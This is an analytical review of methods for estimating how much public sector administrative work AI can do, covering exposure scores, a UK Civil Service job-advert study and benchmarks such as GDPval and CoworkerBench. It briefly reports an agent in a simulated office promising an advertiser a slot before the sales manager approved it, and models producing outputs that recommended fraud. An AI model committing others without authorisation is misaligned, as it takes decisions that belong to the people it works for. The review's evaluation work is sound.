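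Northwestern University quotes the researchers' deeper objection that the method is circular, because the technology being studied is also the measuring instrument. A newer model may rate more tasks as feasible because it can do more or only because its ratings are more confident, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. For the same reason, running the old rubric on a new model can't bring the 2023 scores up to date.

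*AI Exposure Scores* (2026) reviews work by Frank and colleagues, who found that single indices correlate weakly with each other and predict unemployment risk poorly, but that several combined explained 29.8% of the variation in that risk between occupations. However, predicting which occupations lose jobs is easier than stating what share of a ministry's work a model could do, so success at that prediction would not justify a headline percentage. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* calls the scores "conjecture" and not measurements.

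### From "could support" to "could replace"

A job in which every task scores 1 on Eloundou's rubric has 100% exposure, but the rubric only requires a model to halve the time, so the official may still be busy for half the day. On the Turing figure, AI could support 41% of a 7.4-hour day, or about three hours of work. If support means halving the time, the saving is about an hour and a half, before allowing for drafts that turn out to be useless. These figures don't show that any post could be cut, because the remaining work is spread across everybody's day and someone still has to do it.

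Judging whether a model could replace a worker requires a stricter test, which is whether it could do the task with nobody checking. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) comes close to measuring this. The Economic Index tracks how people use Claude, and this edition adds a survey in which about 9,700 users estimated the share of their work tasks that AI could do entirely on its own today. Across occupations, their estimates were systematically lower than the theoretical scores. Anthropic explains this by treating theoretical exposure as an upper bound. The difference between the questions must also contribute, since doing a task alone is a much higher bar than doubling someone's speed.

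Their answers were, in turn, higher than "observed exposure", a measure that Anthropic introduced in March 2026. Anthropic counts the tasks that a model could in theory speed up and that appear often enough in work-related use of Claude. It gives full weight to use that automates a task and half weight to use that assists a person. It then averages the results across the tasks in each job, weighted by the share of time each task takes.

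Observed exposure is far below theoretical exposure. In computing and mathematical jobs, where people use these models most, theoretical exposure was 94% and observed exposure was 33%. Theoretical exposure for office and administrative jobs was 90%. Some clerical work is already well covered, such as data entry at 67%, but 30% of American workers were in jobs with no measurable coverage.

Eloundou's scores mark authorising drug refills as fully exposed, and Anthropic's researchers agree that a model could speed it up, but they had never seen Claude do it. This could be because the model is not good enough, the law requires a person, the software does not connect to the records, or nobody has got round to it. Approving a benefit payment looks like a similar case.

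Observed use is also biased, because it describes one company's customers. Computing and mathematical workers were about 30% of respondents to the June survey but are 4% of American employees. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI*, found that swapping one platform's usage data for another's, with everything else fixed, changed the estimated effect on employment by a factor of 1.9. Consumer and business data from the same company gave effects of opposite sign.

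The problem is worse for government. An official who drafts letters with Copilot does not appear in Anthropic's data, so a low figure for office work may partly reflect which assistant the employer bought. Employers may not know how much their staff use AI either. In the survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, 65% of public sector workers in the EU used generative AI at work, but only 19% said that their organisation had adopted AI. In the UK, use rose from 22% in 2023 to 55%. Official counts would miss much of this use, and a survey can show that it happens but not how well the model did the work.

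## A worked exposure estimate for the UK Civil Service

Ledingham and colleagues, most of whom work at the Government Digital Service, built their exposure estimate from Civil Service job adverts instead of a ready-made list of occupations. Their August 2026 version gives enough detail for a reader to repeat much of the arithmetic, which makes it a good example of how several choices in the method change the estimate.

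### From adverts to scores

The adverts come from the database behind the Civil Service Jobs website and run from October 2019 to March 2026. The researchers began with 409,775 records. They removed duplicates, test entries, adverts with fewer than three identifiable tasks, and some adverts they could not match to workforce statistics. That left 283,484 vacancies, from departments and agencies that employ 94% of civil servants.

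Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, read each advert and listed its tasks in order. This produced 2,729,344 tasks, or 9.6 per vacancy. Its instructions excluded skills, team goals and vague aims such as meeting performance targets, but some vague items got through. From an advert for a senior project manager, the model extracted "Play a key role in project governance", which a human analyst did not count as a task when reading the same advert. Across 200 adverts, the model found an average of 12 tasks per advert and a human reader found 8.

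Sonnet and seven other models then scored every task from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, for the share of its substantive content that current AI systems could perform. A score of 0.3 or 0.4 means AI can produce a first draft but a person does the core reasoning. A score of 0.7 or 0.8 means AI produces the substance, and a person reviews it and handles exceptions. Each task's final score is the average of the eight models' scores.

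The scale measures content, not minutes, so a high score doesn't guarantee a large time saving.

### One role by hand

Suppose an advert lists four tasks, and their average scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Ledingham and colleagues assume that the duties at the top of an advert take up the most time. They give the first task a weight of 1 and multiply by 0.75 for each place down the list, so the weights are 1, 0.75, 0.5625 and 0.4219, which add up to 2.734. Then:

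exposure = (1 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.5625 × 0.3 + 0.4219 × 0.1) ÷ 2.734 ≈ 0.53

In a 37-hour week, these weights give the first task about 13.5 hours and the last about 5.7.

If the advert listed the same tasks in reverse order, the exposure would be 0.37. With equal weights, it would be 0.45. The job is the same in all three cases, but the estimate changes by up to 0.16 depending on the order of the bullet points.

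The order of duties in a job advert is a weak proxy for the hours spent on them. The researchers chose 0.75 after talking to hiring managers and had no time records to test it against. An advert may list the most interesting duty first to attract applicants, even if it takes only an afternoon a month. Managers also reuse old job descriptions. In the researchers' experience, the tasks that Civil Service adverts omit are mostly routine administration, which is likely to have higher exposure, so omitting them would lower the estimates.

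The result also depends on how finely the model splits the advert into tasks. If it split the first task above into two, each scoring 0.8, the role's exposure would rise from 0.53 to 0.62 with no change in the work. This matters because the model splits adverts more finely than a human reader does.

These errors are less serious for the Civil Service as a whole, because some adverts will overstate exposure and others will understate it. Ledingham and colleagues got similar overall results when they repeated their calculations with equal weights and with steeper ones. But an estimate for one job or one small team could be quite inaccurate.

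The choice of weights has a milder effect in their own example, a human resources post with six tasks, from regular reporting (0.68) to communicating with senior leaders (0.26). The role's exposure is 0.44 with the standard weights and 0.43 with equal ones. If each weight is half the one before, it is 0.49, because reporting comes first and gets the most weight.

### Reweighting to the real workforce

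Vacancies are a poor sample of current staff because some departments advertise far more than others for their size. The Department for Work and Pensions employs 17.1% of the staff the study covers but posted 2.9% of the adverts. Its adverts tend to offer many posts each, so its share of advertised posts is higher, at 10.9%, but still below its share of staff.

Ledingham and colleagues corrected for this with a method called raking. Each advert starts with a weight equal to the number of posts it offers. The researchers multiply that weight by the department's true share of staff and divide by its share in the sample. For the Department for Work and Pensions, this first adjustment multiplies the weight by 17.1 ÷ 10.9 ≈ 1.6. They do the same for grade and then for profession, and repeat the cycle until the weights settle.

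The final weights match the official totals for each department, each grade and each profession, but not necessarily for combinations of the three, such as junior policy officials within one department. The human resources post, a single vacancy, represents 1.449 full-time staff.

### Do the models agree?

The eight models rank the tasks by exposure fairly similarly, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.87 between any two models' rankings. Their scores are less consistent in level, averaging 0.27 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.44 for both Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen3. That is a ratio of 1.6, compared with the 3.6 that Yin and colleagues found among their raters.

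The average therefore depends on which eight models the researchers picked. A panel of models like Sonnet would have produced a much lower headline figure.

The models agreed least on clerical work in the most junior grades. For "photocopying and scanning documents", three models gave a score of 0 because a person has to stand at the machine, and Llama gave a 1 because the task is routine and existing technology can do it. The average was 0.44, which almost nobody would defend, since the task either needs a person at the machine or doesn't. The researchers call such disagreements defensible interpretations of the rubric. That seems right, but it means a middling score can hide two incompatible views of a task.

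The scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. The researchers had Sonnet score 5,623 tasks under a baseline prompt, an exact repeat of it and nine altered versions. On the repeat, 95% of scores stayed within 0.1 of the first run. Removing the numeric bands from the rubric lowered scores by 13% on average. With the bands removed, 64% of tasks scored lower, and the distribution of scores shifted 27 times as far as it had on the repeat. Removing the instruction to reason before scoring, or the whole rubric, also had large effects, while most other changes made little difference.

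This test guided the design of the final prompt, which keeps the bands, the reasoning and the rubric, but the test did not include the final prompt itself. The baseline was for estimating how much time AI could save, while the final prompt is for estimating how much of the task's content AI could perform.

### Fifteen reviewers

Ledingham and colleagues also asked fifteen people who develop and evaluate AI tools for the Civil Service to score 71 tasks from ten roles, using the same rubric. The reviewers' and models' average scores were closely correlated (r = 0.89), though the models' scores were slightly lower, by 0.04 on average.

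Individual reviewers agreed poorly with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like Cohen's kappa but for several raters, was 0.36. The alpha for the eight models, across the full set of tasks, was 0.67.

These results are compatible. If each reviewer's score is a shared opinion plus a lot of personal noise, averaging fifteen scores largely cancels the noise. To see how good a match was possible, the researchers repeatedly split the reviewers into groups of eight and seven. The average of the seven correlated at 0.89 with the average of the other eight reviewers and at 0.87 with the average of the eight models. So the models matched the group of seven almost as well as a second panel of experts did.

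That is good evidence that the models reproduce expert opinion about which tasks are more exposed. It is weaker evidence about how exposed the tasks are, because correlation ignores a constant gap. Sonnet's scores correlated with the reviewers' at 0.87 even though they averaged 0.17 lower. The agreement also does not show that the expert opinion is correct. The reviewers build AI tools for a living, they judged the tasks from written descriptions as the models did, and nobody tested a model on the tasks.

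A further check compared the wording of the tasks with that of 680 tasks that people commonly bring to Claude, according to Anthropic's usage data. Tasks that resembled these tended to have higher exposure scores, but the correlation was weak, at 0.28.

### Older models give lower scores

The researchers tested earlier model versions on about 93,000 tasks from 10,000 vacancies, and scores were about 0.1 lower. The average score was 0.34 with Llama 3 70B and 0.44 with its successor. With Amazon's Nova Lite and its successor, the averages were 0.31 and 0.42.

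The gap fits the idea that AI can now do more of the work, but the newer versions may only be scoring more generously. The rest of the panel gives some reason for caution, because its three newest models (Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and Nemotron 3 Super, all released in February or March 2026) gave the three lowest averages. If scores simply tracked progress in AI, their averages should be among the highest.

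Changing the model version also changed how the roles ranked. The correlation between the old and new versions' role scores was 0.54 for Llama and 0.36 for Nova, while the scores of two current models from different companies correlated at 0.68. *Nine Raters, One Index* reports a similar result with British survey data, in which moving between versions of one company's model changed the ratings as much as moving between companies. A department that used a 2024 score to choose which jobs to look at first might now choose quite different ones.

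### What the estimate says

After weighting, the average Civil Service role has an exposure of 0.363, which the researchers take to mean that AI could perform 36.3% of its task content.

They also express exposure in money, multiplying the average salary for each kind of post by the number of staff the vacancy represents and by its exposure. The human resources post has an average salary of £47,770, so the result is £47,770 × 1.449 × 0.444, or about £30,700. The total for all vacancies is £7.5 billion, out of a pay bill of £21.1 billion.

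This figure is the exposure score restated in pounds (7.5 ÷ 21.1 is about 36%), not an estimate of savings. It leaves out the cost of the software and of checking its output, and it values 40% of a person's job at 40% of their salary even if the department still needs the post.

Exposure ranges from 0.29 to 0.45 across departments and from 0.31 to 0.48 across professions, but only from 0.30 to 0.37 across grades. An earlier government estimate, which POLITICO obtained through freedom of information requests, showed a much larger difference between grades. It put routine tasks at 48% of the time of executive officers, a fairly junior grade, and at 0% of the time of senior civil servants, according to Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work*.

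The two estimates measure different things. Senior officials do less routine work, but they do a lot of drafting and analysis, which language models can also help with. Many junior civil servants are prison officers or border staff, whose work is often physical. If adverts omit routine administration, that probably lowers the scores of junior jobs more than those of senior ones.

Differences between tasks within the same role account for 65% of the variation in exposure, and differences between roles account for the other 35%. A role's profession and grade explain very little of the variation between roles. For example, scoring one standard task list for all economists gives an exposure of 0.53 with O*NET and 0.61 with ISCO. The average across 2,818 economist vacancies is 0.39, and individual posts vary widely around it.

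Ledingham and colleagues conclude that exposure depends on how an organisation bundles tasks into roles, and that occupation-level scores miss most of it. This is persuasive for the variation within roles, but some of the variation between roles must come from the adverts, because two managers can describe the same job differently. They found that the number of tasks in an advert had little to do with how much its scores varied, but that doesn't rule out an effect from wording or order.

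### Four types of role

Two roles with the same average can be very different. One might consist entirely of half-automatable tasks, while the other mixes tasks AI could do with tasks it couldn't touch. The researchers therefore sort roles by average exposure and by how much exposure varies among the role's tasks:

| Type of role | Average exposure | Variation between tasks | Full-time equivalent staff | Pay bill |
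|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulated | Lower (0.32) | Low | 276,730 | £12.9bn |
| Concentrated | Lower (0.35) | High | 92,053 | £3.6bn |
| Augmentation | High (0.47) | High | 92,197 | £3.3bn |
| Displacement | High (0.48) | Low | 30,730 | £1.2bn |

The staff numbers follow almost entirely from the rule that defines the groups. "High" average exposure means the top quarter of staff, and displacement roles are the quarter of that group whose scores vary least. Displacement roles therefore make up 6.25% of the 491,710 staff in the study, or about 30,730 people. If the researchers had split the workforce at the median both times, the share would have been 25%, or about 123,000 people. They say that the data show no natural break at the quartile and that the typology is only illustrative.

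"Displacement" is also a strong word for jobs with an average exposure of 0.48, because by the study's measure people would still do about half the work. The researchers use the word to mean that these roles have no large set of low-exposure tasks to build a new job around, and they don't predict that the roles will disappear.

The role worked by hand above shows that a label can depend on the order in which tasks are listed. The role scores 0.53 in the original order and counts as augmentation, but reversing the order lowers its score to 0.37, below the cut-off of 0.417, so it counts as concentrated.

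*Beyond Automation* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, classed about 18% of Civil Service jobs as ones that AI could fully automate. It estimated £1.1 billion in cost reductions from these jobs and £5.2 billion in productivity gains from redesigning others. The 2026 version drops the fully automatable category, which is a clear improvement because a high score on a list of advertised duties can't show that the job could be done without a person.

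### Fewer adverts for exposed jobs

The researchers also asked whether the Civil Service now recruits less for exposed jobs. They grouped vacancies by department, profession and grade, which gave 949 groups with enough adverts to analyse. They compared the number of posts each group advertised per month before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The comparison allows for lasting differences between groups and for months in which the whole service hired more or less.

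Groups with higher exposure advertised relatively fewer posts. In the second year after ChatGPT's release, from November 2023 to October 2024, a group whose exposure was one standard deviation (about 0.05) higher advertised about 10% fewer posts, or roughly four fewer a year for a typical group advertising three a month. The effect was about 5% in the first year, which was not quite statistically significant. In later years it stayed at 10% to 12%. The result held when the researchers dropped the largest groups, changed the minimum group size and allowed for a separate trend in administrative grades.

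So the pattern is probably real, but there are good reasons not to read it as the effect of AI.

The large Copilot trials in government began only in autumn 2024, as the second year was ending, but some officials were already using chatbots on their own initiative, and some managers may have held back posts in anticipation of AI. Ledingham and colleagues have no data on which departments used AI, so they can't check either possibility.

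Adverts for the more exposed groups of jobs were also falling behind between October 2021 and November 2022, before ChatGPT existed, compared with the first year of the data. This drift was more than half the size of the second-year effect. The researchers suggest that the pandemic may have distorted the early figures. When they measured from July 2021 instead, the second-year effect shrank by about a fifth but remained significant. They are right that a drift before ChatGPT can't be an effect of AI, but whatever caused it may have continued afterwards.

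Remote work is one possible confounder, because jobs done on a computer tend to be both exposed to AI and easy to do from home. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, UK online vacancies fell for exposed occupations after 2022 whichever of nine models scored the exposure. When the researchers allowed jobs suited to remote work to follow their own trend, the scores from seven of the nine models gave significant rises instead, and the pooled estimate was indistinguishable from zero. Ledingham and colleagues report no robustness check that makes this adjustment.

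The wider labour market shows a similar pattern. *Canaries in the column?* (Schlicht, 2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, found that UK online job adverts fell by 15% in the most exposed third of occupations and by 6% in the least exposed third. But at about the same time, firms had hired too many people after the pandemic, were adjusting to remote work and faced higher labour costs, so Schlicht considers it premature to attribute this pattern to AI with any confidence. The Civil Service recruits from the same market and had its own pressures, including a target to cut headcount after the pandemic.

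Fewer adverts need not mean fewer staff, either. Ledingham and colleagues found in published staff numbers that exposed groups had shrunk slightly more than others, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only six annual figures per group, the check could hardly have been conclusive. Adverts are still a sensible place to look first for any cuts caused by AI. Resignations and retirements made up 74% of departures in 2026, and government policy is to avoid compulsory redundancies, so any cuts would probably come from not replacing people who leave.

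### Redesigning the jobs

Finally, the researchers asked a language model, Sonnet 4.6, how jobs exposed to AI might change. They gave it a sample of 10,000 augmentation roles and told it to replace any task that AI could now handle with a new one that would make the role more productive. They did not give it the exposure scores.

It changed at least one task in 96% of roles, but replaced only 12% of tasks overall. About two thirds of the replacements explicitly involved reviewing or checking AI output. In the human resources post, for example, producing regular reports became reviewing AI-generated reports, checking the data and explaining the trends. Across the sample, assurance work such as audits and quality checks rose from 8.7% of working time to 14.5%, while administration fell from 30% to 24.6%.

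The swaps freed an average of 2.7 hours a week in about half of the roles. The work the model generated to fill those hours was mostly trackers, summaries and other routine reporting, which was more exposed than the officials' existing work. Average exposure across the sample fell only slightly, from 0.456 to 0.447.

Even that small fall may be partly due to wording, because "review the AI-drafted report" scores lower than "write the report" whether or not the official's day changes much. The hours figures are no more reliable, since they depend on the model's estimate of where each new task ranks in the list.

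A second exercise assumed that each of 80 teams would lose one post and had another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, reorganise the remaining work. The model cut the number of distinct roles by 18%, mostly by merging similar ones, and never chose a senior role to lose a post. Junior posts fell by 14%. No manager or postholder reviewed the results. The researchers warn that cutting junior posts could erode the experience that people need to oversee AI.

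Checking AI output and handling the cases it got wrong was again the largest category of new work, at 39% of the additions. A separate model gave these tasks an average score of about 0.5, which on the study's scale means AI could do around half of the checking too.

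## Testing models directly on administrative tasks

Exposure scores are opinions about what a model could do with a task. A more direct method is to give the model the task and examine its output.

### How to run a test

To find out whether a model can answer a department's letters as well as its officials can, evaluators should start with a random sample of real letters. If staff choose the letters, they will probably choose clear ones, and the model will look better than it would on ordinary post. The sample also has to be large enough to give a precise estimate. If 18 out of 20 replies are fit to send, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. If 180 out of 200 are, the range narrows to about 85% to 93%.

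The model and the officials need the same letters, guidance and instructions, or the test will partly measure who had the better files. The officials then write their replies without the model, which gives the baseline. This step is expensive, but without it a score of 90% means little, because officials make mistakes too and the model may be making fewer.

The marking should be a blind comparison, in which judges who know the subject read the official's reply and the model's and record a win, a tie or a loss for the model. Blinding limits the effect of the judges' opinions of AI on their marks, but it is rarely perfect because models have recognisable writing styles.

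Finally, the evaluators report the wins, ties and losses along with the time taken, the cost and how serious the failures were. For example, one model might tie with the official on 95 letters in 100 but give the parent a wrong deadline in the other five, while a second ties on 80 and writes slightly clumsier replies to the other 20. The first model has the better score, but most departments would be wise to choose the second.

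### The Australian summaries

People easily outperformed a language model in an early blind test in government, made public in September 2024. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, wanted to know whether a model could summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. Amazon Web Services ran the test. Riotact (2024) reports that the model and ASIC staff were given identical instructions to find references to ASIC and explain them.

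Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* reproduces an account of the marking. Ten staff members wrote summaries, and reviewers who did not know that the exercise involved AI scored these and the model's for coherence, length, references to ASIC, references to regulation and identification of recommendations. The staff scored 81% and the model 47%, with staff ahead on every criterion and every submission. The reviewers found wrong information, missing nuance and misplaced context in the model's summaries.

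The method was sound, but the model was Llama2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* adds that the team had limited time to tune it. Futurism took the result as a sign that AI models are a poor replacement for human workers in most organisations, but a test of one model on one kind of document doesn't support nearly so broad a conclusion.

Later tests suggest that models have become much better at summarising. *Green summarisation*, from Defra, the UK's environment department, reports that language models had already produced high-quality summaries in earlier trials there. The team then asked whether smaller models running on local computers could do the job at a fraction of the cost. In Germany, *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) scored 39 models on summarising, answering questions and extracting topics from German texts. It compared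 summaries with reference texts and also used other language models as judges. This is a reasonable way to rank models, but it can't show whether any of them beats an official. Humans have probably lost the lead they had in 2024, at least for ordinary summaries, but the evidence is less direct than ASIC's test.

### Sorting consultation responses

When a government consults the public on a new rule, officials read the responses and sort them into themes. The Incubator for AI, a team inside the UK government, built Consult, a tool that proposes themes for each question and assigns responses to them. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested it on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures and judged it generally good at assigning responses to themes.

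Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of the tool's labels that the human reviewers accept, and recall is the share of the reviewers' labels that the tool found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Consult scored 0.76. If the reviewers and the tool each assigned 100 labels, 76 would match. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation*, a summary of the report, gives a median review time of 23 seconds, which suggests that the reviewers checked the tool's labels instead of coding each response from scratch. If so, the score may be slightly too high, because people tend to accept a plausible label they are shown.

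According to the same summary, the mismatch of about a quarter had a negligible effect on the overall ranking of themes. This is possible because a consultation report mostly depends on totals. If the tool misses a fifth of the responses on every theme, the themes stay in the same order. The errors would matter more for a point that only a handful of people raised, which could be lost entirely, and in a task like deciding benefit claims, where one person's wrong label doesn't cancel out another's.

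The government's archived page, *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, estimates that about 500 consultations a year cost £20 million to process and that initial testing suggested Consult would be 400 times cheaper. That is £40,000 per consultation now and £100 with the tool. The £100 can't include much checking, because at 23 seconds each, reviewing 10,000 responses would take about 64 hours and reviewing 100,000 about 640. The government has said it will use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response, though they will still look over the themes and the sorting on a dashboard. Most of the saving depends on that decision, and so does how much a score of 0.76 matters.

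### Questions about tax and benefits

GOV.UK Chat answers the public's questions about government services, such as tax, benefits and visas, using only guidance from the government's website. It now runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Its developers have tested it since the first prototype, at each stage asking experts to assess the responses and the pages the system retrieved (Government Digital Service, *The findings of our first generative AI experiment*, 2024). The team later settled on six criteria, including groundedness, which means that a response strictly follows the guidance it draws on (Government Digital Service, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026).

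*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that GOV.UK Chat's latest published accuracy is 90% across all topics, up from 76% at the earliest benchmark. It covers two pilots with more than 10,000 users and 26,000 questions. Subject experts and automated tools mark the answers, and an answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content. Many of the inaccurate answers address only part of the question. The missing part may be harmless, or it may be the exception that applies to the person asking.

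Accuracy describes the answers that people receive, and some people receive none. The tool answers 88% of the questions that fall within its scope. If the 90% applies to those:

accurate answers = 0.88 × 0.90 ≈ 79% of in-scope questions

Of the rest, 12% get no answer and about 9% get an inaccurate one. The department considers the scores in line with industry benchmarks and higher than those of widely used consumer assistants on government questions. It does not compare them with scores for helpline staff, so it is unclear whether people would have got better answers by phone.

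The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British charity initiative, got less encouraging results when it put common tax questions to the tool in May 2026, including who has to file a tax return and who is exempt from new digital reporting rules. LITRG's *New GOV.UK chatbot* reports some encouraging results and others that exposed limitations. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) concludes from the same test that the tool can help people find the right page, but that its accuracy may still be limited. Hand-picked questions can't refute the 90% figure, since tax may be harder than the average topic, but the results are a reason to publish accuracy by topic.

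All of these tests use questions about what the guidance says. Deciding a claim also means applying the guidance to somebody's income, address and history. Some pilot users wanted an adviser who could see their personal information, but GOV.UK Chat can't do this, so its 90% result doesn't measure how often a model would decide a benefit claim or a visa application correctly.

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, has released CitizenQuery-UK so that anyone can test models on questions from citizens. According to Dalerci and colleagues, it contains 22,000 queries with synthetically generated responses. Its size makes it useful for comparing models, but matching a machine-written answer is a weaker standard than matching a good official's answer. Similar benchmarks cover UK public health guidance and Chinese government affairs.

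### Benchmarks for choosing a model

Several of these public-sector benchmarks exist mainly to help governments choose a model. Dalerci and colleagues work for Bundesdruckerei, the German state's printing and security company, and say that German public bodies often choose models because of media coverage or because the supplier is German. Their results give little support for choosing models this way. No model came first on everything, and larger models were not reliably better. They wrote some of the test material themselves and kept it private, because a model may have seen public test questions during training. *MÖVE* also covers energy use, the provider's transparency and alignment with German constitutional values, which exposure scores don't measure.

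*From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) describes a Dutch counterpart, developed for the City of Amsterdam and other public bodies, that rates more than 30 models for quality, bias and efficiency. *GovRelBench* (2025) is much narrower, scoring how relevant a model's text is to the government domain. A well-phrased letter that misstated a rule could still score well.

*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 1,300 benchmark papers for tests that follow a whole process, are realistic, are specific to the public sector and report the measures that public bodies need. No benchmark met all four criteria. Commercial testers may have little reason to fill the gap. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) leave government out of their benchmark because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from elsewhere.

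### GDPval

The most thorough blind comparison between models and professionals is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark that covers nine sectors, including government. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or presentation that the expert produced. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and OpenAI has published 220 of them, five for each occupation.

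The government occupations are compliance officers, administrative services managers, social workers, recreation workers, and first-line supervisors of police and detectives. OpenAI counted an occupation as knowledge work if at least 60% of its tasks were not physical, then chose the five in each sector with the highest total earnings. This rule leaves out benefit officers, tax inspectors and policy advisers, who do much of the work in a typical ministry.

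For each of the 220 published tasks, experts in the relevant occupation looked at the request and files, then ranked the unlabelled results. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts marked each attempt. The blinding was imperfect, partly because xAI's model, Grok, occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts marking the same comparison agreed 71% of the time, so the results depend a good deal on personal judgment.

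Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model at launch, and the judges rated 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the expert's. Government was among the sectors where the strongest models came close to matching the experts, and Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* also named government as a strength of Claude Opus 4.1. But the government result is based on 25 tasks, so each task accounts for four percentage points of the score.

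Models then improved quickly. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 beat or tied the professionals in 70.9% of comparisons, according to AINews' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 to boost professional productivity and agentic work*. The leading models of 2026 match or exceed the experts overall. The public scores that Epoch AI republishes are aggregates, so they don't show how the newest models do on the 25 government tasks. Government was one of the better sectors at launch, so it has probably not fallen behind.

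#### What a win rate is worth in time

Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out how much time a model would save if an expert tried it once, reviewed the result, and redid the task whenever the result wasn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's time, R the expert's review time, w the model's win rate and H the time the expert takes alone. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected time for an expert using it is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes. GPT-5 alone was 90 times faster than the expert, but the expert using GPT-5 was only 1.12 times faster than the expert working alone.

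Under this formula, the model saves time only if w is above a break-even point of (M + R) ÷ H, which is about 28% for these tasks. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed the experts down. For the parent's letter, drafting takes one minute, checking takes ten, and an official working alone takes 30, so the break-even point is 11 ÷ 30, or 37% of drafts.

If ties count as usable and the other times stay the same, GPT-5.2's rate of 70.9% would cut the expected time to about 230 minutes, and a model that never lost would cut it to about 114 minutes.

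The formula ignores that an expert would often repair a poor draft instead of starting again, which makes it pessimistic, but it also ignores the harm from catastrophic mistakes that slip through, which makes it optimistic. Other experts re-examined the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. They rated about 29% of those results as unfit for use, including about 3% as catastrophic, such as recommending fraud or giving a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so up to 18% of all its work was unfit and up to 2% was catastrophic. In most of the other losses the work was usable but the original expert's was better, and in 23% of all losses these experts preferred the model's version.

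#### Complete instructions and no colleagues

GDPval tasks come with all their instructions and files, but an official's work often doesn't. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this matters by cutting the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests, and its main difficulty was working out the context.

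GDPval also leaves out tasks that need extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data, an organisation's own software or communication between people. Most casework needs at least two of these. A social work task in the benchmark might involve writing a report from a set of notes, for example, but not phoning the school to ask about a gap in them.

Models also did best on tasks that take an expert less than two hours, and their win rate declined steadily as tasks got longer. Many administrative tasks are short, which favors models, but they are often short because they are one step in a longer process.

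### A working day with colleagues

Newer benchmarks put an agent in a simulated office. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a job for one day, with email, chat, a calendar and files. Other language models play the coworkers, who each have their own goals and authority. The 100 tasks cover 60 occupations and involve ordinary work, such as updating a schedule or telling people about a change. An agent passes only if it does everything required and nothing forbidden.

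The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 68.2% of tasks in a single attempt. Over three attempts, it passed 84% of tasks at least once and 50% every time. If it were equally likely to pass every task, it would have passed only about 32% all three times (0.682³), so its failures are concentrated in particular tasks. A manager could in principle find out which half of the work the agent does reliably and delegate only that.

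Technical checks are ones an agent can pass alone with what it has, while organisational checks depend on other people. Agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the organisational ones. In one task, the agent runs a television schedule and has to move a local show. The schedule itself was fine, but in two of three attempts GPT-6.2 Astra offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had agreed to it. An official would make the same mistake by promising a claimant a payment date before the finance team had approved it.

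The researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed during development, so a normal working day would probably be easier, but the language model that marked the runs tended to be too lenient. The researchers also had 54 professionals do the same kind of simulated day. Working alone, they met 39.6% of the checks and fully passed only 6.2% of the days. They were new to the company and their clock ran eight times faster than real time, so these results are a lower bound on human performance, and an official with a year in the post would surely do much better.

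The best models get roughly similar scores on two other office benchmarks. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports a test of 18 models on simulated nine-hour days. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of them and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 models completed less than 20%. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* tests models on tasks of several hours in investment banking, corporate law and consulting, with real office software. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest score, 75.5%.

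### Where models match officials, and how they fail

The evidence that models match professionals is strongest for tasks that supply all the materials and end in a document, such as a report from given files, a spreadsheet, a summary or a reply based on approved wording. On these tasks, judges who don't know who produced the work now prefer the model's version or have no preference more than half the time. The professionals were mostly Americans, not ministry officials, but this seems unlikely to matter much for tasks like drafting a compliance report. Models also sort large numbers of responses into themes well enough to be used when only the totals matter.

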